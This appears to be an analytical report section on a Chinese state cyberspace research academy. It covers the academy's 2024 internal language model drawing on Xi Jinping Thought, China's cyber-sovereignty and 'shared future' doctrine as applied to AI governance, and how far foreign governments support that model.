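The published summaries of the academy's 2025 and 2026 reports do not mention loss of human control over AI. Xi told the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference that AI must always remain under human control, and a *People's Daily* commentary quoted the speech in August, more than two months before the academy's latest books came out, so the subject is clearly not off limits in China. More likely, the academy follows its parent's responsibilities, which centre on content, data and the conduct of online services. The summaries also cover each long book in only a page or so, and the full Chinese text may discuss control somewhere. If it does, the academy and the state media did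 not consider it a main finding.

### The 2024 language model

The academy got far more foreign attention for a large language model than for anything it has written about AI. The magazine it hosts announced the model on WeChat on 20 May 2024. Table.Media (2024), a German news service, gives the Chinese name as 网信研究大模型应用, roughly "large model application for cyberspace research".

The model drew on seven databases. Six were mostly about information technology and came from the CAC, according to an Associated Press report in The Independent, *China's latest AI chatbot is trained on President Xi Jinping's political ideology*. The seventh was Xi Jinping Thought, the official name for Xi's political doctrine. The system could outline reports, write summaries, answer questions and translate between Chinese and English. The academy launched it for internal use. A news report quoted in Language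 Log's *AI based on Xi Jinping Thought* (2024) describes it as still in internal testing and not open-sourced.

According to the announcement, users could choose among "different categories of knowledge bases" when asking questions. This sounds like a common design in which the software searches a chosen set of documents and a language model writes an answer from the relevant passages. If so, "trained on Xi Jinping Thought" is a loose description, because the doctrine would be reference material and might not have changed the model itself. The academy probably adapted an existing Chinese model, because training one from scratch would have been expensive for an office assistant. That model could have been open-source even though the academy kept its own application closed.

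Chandler and Gordon (2024), in *China's answer to OpenAI is a Xi Jinping chatbot*, a *Fortune* newsletter, report that both the *Financial Times* and *The Wall Street Journal* called the system "Chat Xi PT". Chandler could easily imagine such a model being used to enforce ideological orthodoxy, but acknowledged that nobody knew whether the public would ever get to use it.

Table.Media objected that the system was nothing like ChatGPT. It described the model as an aid to digital administration, useful for tasks such as navigating databases, with Xi's philosophy in a secondary role. The list of functions supports this reading, because a policy institute would want a tool for drafting outlines and translating documents. Other Chinese apps for studying Xi's ideas also already existed.

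The concern about orthodoxy still applies on a smaller scale. The other six databases were also official material, so an official who used the tool to draft a report would tend to get the approved view in the approved wording. The size of the seventh database relative to the others is also unclear, so the six-to-one count is not enough to judge how much the doctrine mattered.

It's unclear what happened to the model. There is no known public release, and the coverage of the academy's 2025 and 2026 reports doesn't mention it. The CAC's filing lists are unlikely to show whether it is still in use, because the generative AI measures exempt tools that aren't offered to the public. The academy's staff may still use it, or they may have switched to one of the much stronger Chinese models released since.

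## What does it argue for in global AI governance?

The academy argues that states should govern the internet together as equals, with each in charge of the internet within its own borders, and that poorer countries need help to catch up. Its world reports of 2025 and 2026 extend this position to AI, but only in general terms. The more detailed Chinese proposals, such as those on the United Nations and export controls, come from other institutes or from the government.

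### The shared-future formula

Xi proposed a "community with a shared future in cyberspace" at Wuzhen on 16 December 2015. The phrase is vague, but the government spelled out what it meant by it in March 2017, when the foreign ministry and the CAC published the *International Strategy of Cooperation on Cyberspace*. The strategy has four principles:

- **Peace.** Countries should settle disputes without force and avoid an arms race in cyberspace.
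- **Sovereignty.** Each government has authority over the networks and online activity on its territory, and makes its own rules without foreign interference.
- **Shared governance.** All countries, large or small, have an equal part in making international rules.
- **Shared benefits.** Developing countries should get more money and technical help.

Sovereignty is the most important principle because it determines what the others mean in practice. "Shared governance" treats states as equals, regardless of how much say their citizens have. The strategy also endorses free expression and the free flow of information, but lets each government decide how to balance them against security and public order. Foreign objections to censorship can therefore count as interference.

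Under China's strategy, international governance should be "multilateral" first, meaning between states, and only then open to others. Companies, engineers and civil society groups have a place, but governments take the lead on public policy and security. The main alternative is "multistakeholder" governance, in which governments and all these groups work out rules together. ICANN, the American non-profit that coordinates the internet's domain names, works roughly this way.

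National law applies under both models, so they differ most clearly in how international rules are made, such as a standard for labelling AI-generated video across borders. Under the Chinese model, states would negotiate the standard, preferably at the UN, and consult companies and researchers. Under the other model, companies, engineers and campaigners could draft it themselves, and governments would be one of several participants.

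### How the academy applies it to AI

The academy's 2025 China report credited China with taking the shared-future community "into a new stage", according to China Daily. The 2026 world report also describes the community as entering a new stage, but according to Xinhua, it credits international organisations and major countries working together. The two reports have different subjects, which may explain the change. Even so, the new wording presents a Chinese slogan as a shared international project, and the published summaries don't name any government that has agreed to that description.

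The academy describes AI development as a race between countries. Its 2025 world report found them both cooperating and competing over research, technical standards and infrastructure. According to Xinhuanet, the 2026 edition finds major countries writing AI into their national strategies, drawing up rules and trying to seize the initiative. Yet the Chongqing news site 华龙网 reported that at the launch the academy also described global AI governance as steadily improving. Both could be true, but a race gives countries a reason to resist common limits, and the summaries don't explain how that resistance is being overcome. Zhejiang Daily mentions continuing cooperation on AI governance, cross-border data and cybercrime, but gives no examples.

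The academy's clearest argument about AI concerns inequality between countries. The 2026 world report warns of a new "intelligence divide" that widens the existing gap, according to 中国网's *2026年世界互联网大会蓝皮书发布* (2026), a repost from the state broadcaster CCTV. The same item repeats the doubtful forecast that AI will add $22.3 trillion to the world economy by 2030, without giving a source. Even if that total were sound, it wouldn't show which countries would gain, which is the academy's concern.

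Some coverage also attributes to the academy a policy proposal that isn't clearly its own. In the German-language summary from state radio, *Blaubücher der Welt-Internet-Konferenz 2026 veröffentlicht*, a line about China's call for a global AI governance mechanism directly follows the report's findings and reads like one of them. In CCTV's Chinese text, the line is a remark by Cyrus Hodes, founder of the group AI Safety Connect, who was praising China's policy. The academy very likely agrees with it.

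The official summaries of the 2025 and 2026 books don't mention the UN's role or export restrictions. The closest thing to an institutional position is the 2017 strategy, which the academy's parent co-published. It gives the UN "a leading role" in coordinating countries' positions and building consensus. It also says that no country should use its advantages to undermine the security of other countries' technology supply chains. That clause fits China's present objections to American controls on AI chips, but the strategy predates the main controls by more than five years.

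### Who writes the conference's AI reports?

The WIC, which organises the Wuzhen Summit, has published several reports on AI that are more specific than the academy's summaries. These reports are credited to others, though the WIC's name and website make them easy to mistake for the academy's work.

| Report | Date | Credited to |
|---|---|---|
| *World Internet Development Report* | Yearly, most recently November 2026 | The academy, as lead author |
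| *Research Report on Global AI Governance* | 2024 | Fifteen Chinese institutions, without the academy |
| *Promoting Global Digital Infrastructure Development and Bridging the Digital Divide* | November 2025 | The WIC's think tank programme; a CAICT director presented it |
| *Global Artificial Intelligence Standards Development Report* | November 2025 | CAICT and the International AI Governance Association |
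| *Evolution Trends, Multidimensional Impacts and Cooperative Governance Paths of the Global Intelligence Divide* | April 2026 | A laboratory at Zhijiang Lab, also spelled Zhejiang Lab |
| *全球智能鸿沟的演变态势与普惠路径研究* (on the same divide) | April 2026 | Zhejiang University's international communication centre and the Wuzhen Institute of Digital Civilization |

The Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences' 2024 *Research Report on Global AI Governance* is the fullest statement of the Chinese position of these reports. Its first principle is respect for national sovereignty, which means that companies selling AI abroad should follow the laws of the buyer's country and that nobody should use AI to interfere in another country's affairs. The report calls the UN the main channel for AI governance and proposes a new international body under it, as well as emergency contacts between the major powers. It accuses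 "some countries" of "technological blockades", and elsewhere lists American export controls on advanced chips. It does not cover military AI.

The paper concedes that large technology companies are the main players in writing and carrying out global AI rules. If so, an agreement between governments would leave out much of the rule-making unless it also bound those companies.

The first of the two April 2026 reports attributes the intelligence divide to the cost of computing power, closed commercial models and the concentration of talent. World Internet Conference (2026) summarises its remedies as open infrastructure, international public goods, open-source software, local training and a stronger voice for developing countries at the UN. The report also argues that poorer countries suffer much of the environmental harm from AI, through energy and chip supply chains, while getting little of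 the profit. The second report, by a group under Fang Xingdong of Zhejiang University, adds a "Rule Divide" to the gaps in computing, data and skills.

The emphasis on open source is reasonable, since a free model lowers the cost of entry, and it also suits China. In *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, a study from Fudan University in Shanghai, Yao (2026) counts open-source models among the public goods that China supplies to the world.

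The academy is just as hard to find in the WIC's working programmes. The World Internet Conference's *Leads of AI Safety and Governance Promotion Program* (2025) names Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge as the leaders of the conference's AI safety programme. The standards report came from a separate programme under the WIC's AI committee. The report's credits name Wei Kai of CAICT and John Higgins of the International AI Governance Association as leaders, and SESEC's *Global AI Standards Development Report Released in China in 2025* reports that Higgins presented the findings.

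The think tank programme began in November 2024 with 60 institutions from Europe and Asia, according to China Daily (2024). The academy could be one of them, but China Daily (2025) doesn't list it among the speakers at the programme's seminar a year later. It does list CAICT, Tencent's research institute and Zhejiang Lab. CAICT, which belongs to a rival ministry, is therefore more visible in the WIC's AI work than the CAC's own academy, whose known contribution is still the two annual books.

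### Shanghai and Wuzhen

China now has a second channel for AI diplomacy, this one with governments as members. In July 2026, around the time of Shanghai's annual World Artificial Intelligence Conference, representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization in the city, Xinhua reported. That is a respectable start for a new organisation, but only about 15 percent of the UN's 193 members. Signing shows interest in joining more than agreement with China's view of sovereignty, since a government may simply want training, computing power or cheaper technology.

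The new organisation is a more natural place than Wuzhen for governments to negotiate, because governments didn't found the WIC and it can't commit them to anything. If the Shanghai organisation becomes active, Wuzhen will probably matter less for formal AI diplomacy.

The Wuzhen summit still has many other functions. World Internet Conference (2024) lists its main parts as forums, technology awards, a trade expo, a start-up competition and a showcase of projects that supposedly advance the shared-future community. The conference's review of 2025, in China Daily (2026), covers AI alongside cross-border shopping, computing power and digital cultural heritage. Companies and academics who have no seat in an intergovernmental organisation can take part in all of this.

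A forum on internet law at the 2026 summit illustrates the mix of speakers and topics. It allowed a useful exchange of views but created no obligations. Guangming Online reports that the speakers included a Laotian deputy minister, an Indonesian official, a Tencent data lawyer and the China head of a British trade council. A Tencent representative described pirated short dramas appearing online while the original was still in production. An academic from the University of Macau warned that badly governed AI could endanger human survival. Wu Shenkuo, a law professor at Beijing Normal University, proposed combining voluntary standards with binding law.

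### Is China winning support for its model?

Foreign analysts tend to see the CAC's international work as an attempt to change who makes the rules. The best-known study is *China's cyber vision*, by the Australian security think tank ASPI. It argues that the CAC is trying to build a new consensus on internet governance through forums such as Wuzhen, and that the Communist Party uses cyberspace to shape what people say at home and abroad.

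The evidence for that intention is strong. Two CAC affiliates helped found the WIC, and the conference takes Xi's formula as its guiding vision and publicizes foreign and Chinese projects as examples of it in practice. The academy then writes the annual account of progress. According to CCTV, its 2026 China report found that Chinese ideas had won "broad international recognition".

Foreign officials do seem to pick up some of China's wording. Guangming Online reported that the Laotian deputy minister at the law forum called for wide consultation, joint participation and shared results, which is very close to China's standard diplomatic phrase, "extensive consultation, joint contribution, and shared benefits". But officials often borrow a host's wording out of politeness, and a Chinese reporter or translator may have made the two phrases more alike. The Indonesian official at the same forum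 wanted to learn from China "and other countries", which does not show agreement with China's position.

*Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC)* (Acharya, 2026), a paper for an Indian military think tank, puts more weight on domestic motives. Acharya argues that China's main concern online has been keeping Western liberal ideas out, and that it has promoted "cyber sovereignty" at the UN since 2003. That was eight years before the CAC's earliest predecessor existed, so the CAC inherited this argument. The paper is less reliable on the institutes. It lists CAICT among the technical bodies that work under the CAC's guidance, although CAICT belongs to the industry ministry, and it leaves the academy off the list.

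The rest of the world hasn't given up the multistakeholder model. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus the results of its 20-year review of internet policy, according to *Developments in the internet governance environment October to December 2025*, a survey by Germany's domain registry, DENIC. The review made the Internet Governance Forum, where governments, companies and civil society groups meet, a permanent UN body. China went along with this, so its preference for state leadership doesn't stop it from accepting mixed forums, at least when they can't make binding decisions.

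The Chinese reply to critics is that the current system is already unfair. The Zhejiang Lab report, published by the World Internet Conference, argues in its abstract that developed nations control the agenda and leave most developing countries as "rule-takers". ISSI, a Pakistani institute, also argues that a few advanced states shouldn't dominate AI governance. *Experts praise Beijing's role in bridging global AI divide* (Yang, 2026) quotes the Fudan scholar Jiang Tianjiao on how poorer countries become dependent: they have valuable local data but too little computing power, so the data goes abroad for processing and the profits stay there.

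The complaint is largely right about technology, since a country without chips, data centres or engineers has little influence over how companies build AI, whatever its formal rights. It is only partly right about rules, because developing countries can vote at the UN, where the General Assembly passed two resolutions on AI in 2024. The 2024 Chinese report itself cites both resolutions as progress, along with national AI policies in Kenya, Egypt and Kazakhstan.

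Dividing the world into developed rule-makers and developing rule-takers is also misleading, because China doesn't fit the second group. The academy's own index ranked China second in the world in every edition whose results are known, and China has written its own AI rules since 2022. A smaller country that copied China's rules would still be taking rules from a major power, though it might prefer them to American or European ones.

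Export controls raise a similar problem. The Fudan University study argues that controls, technology alliances and diverging standards narrow smaller countries' choices and raise the cost of working across borders. That is plausible, especially for countries that need equipment from both sides. But China is a main target of American chip controls and would benefit from their removal, so its interests overlap only partly with those of smaller countries. Sovereignty alone would not close the gap either, since a government with full authority over its networks still needs chips and electricity.
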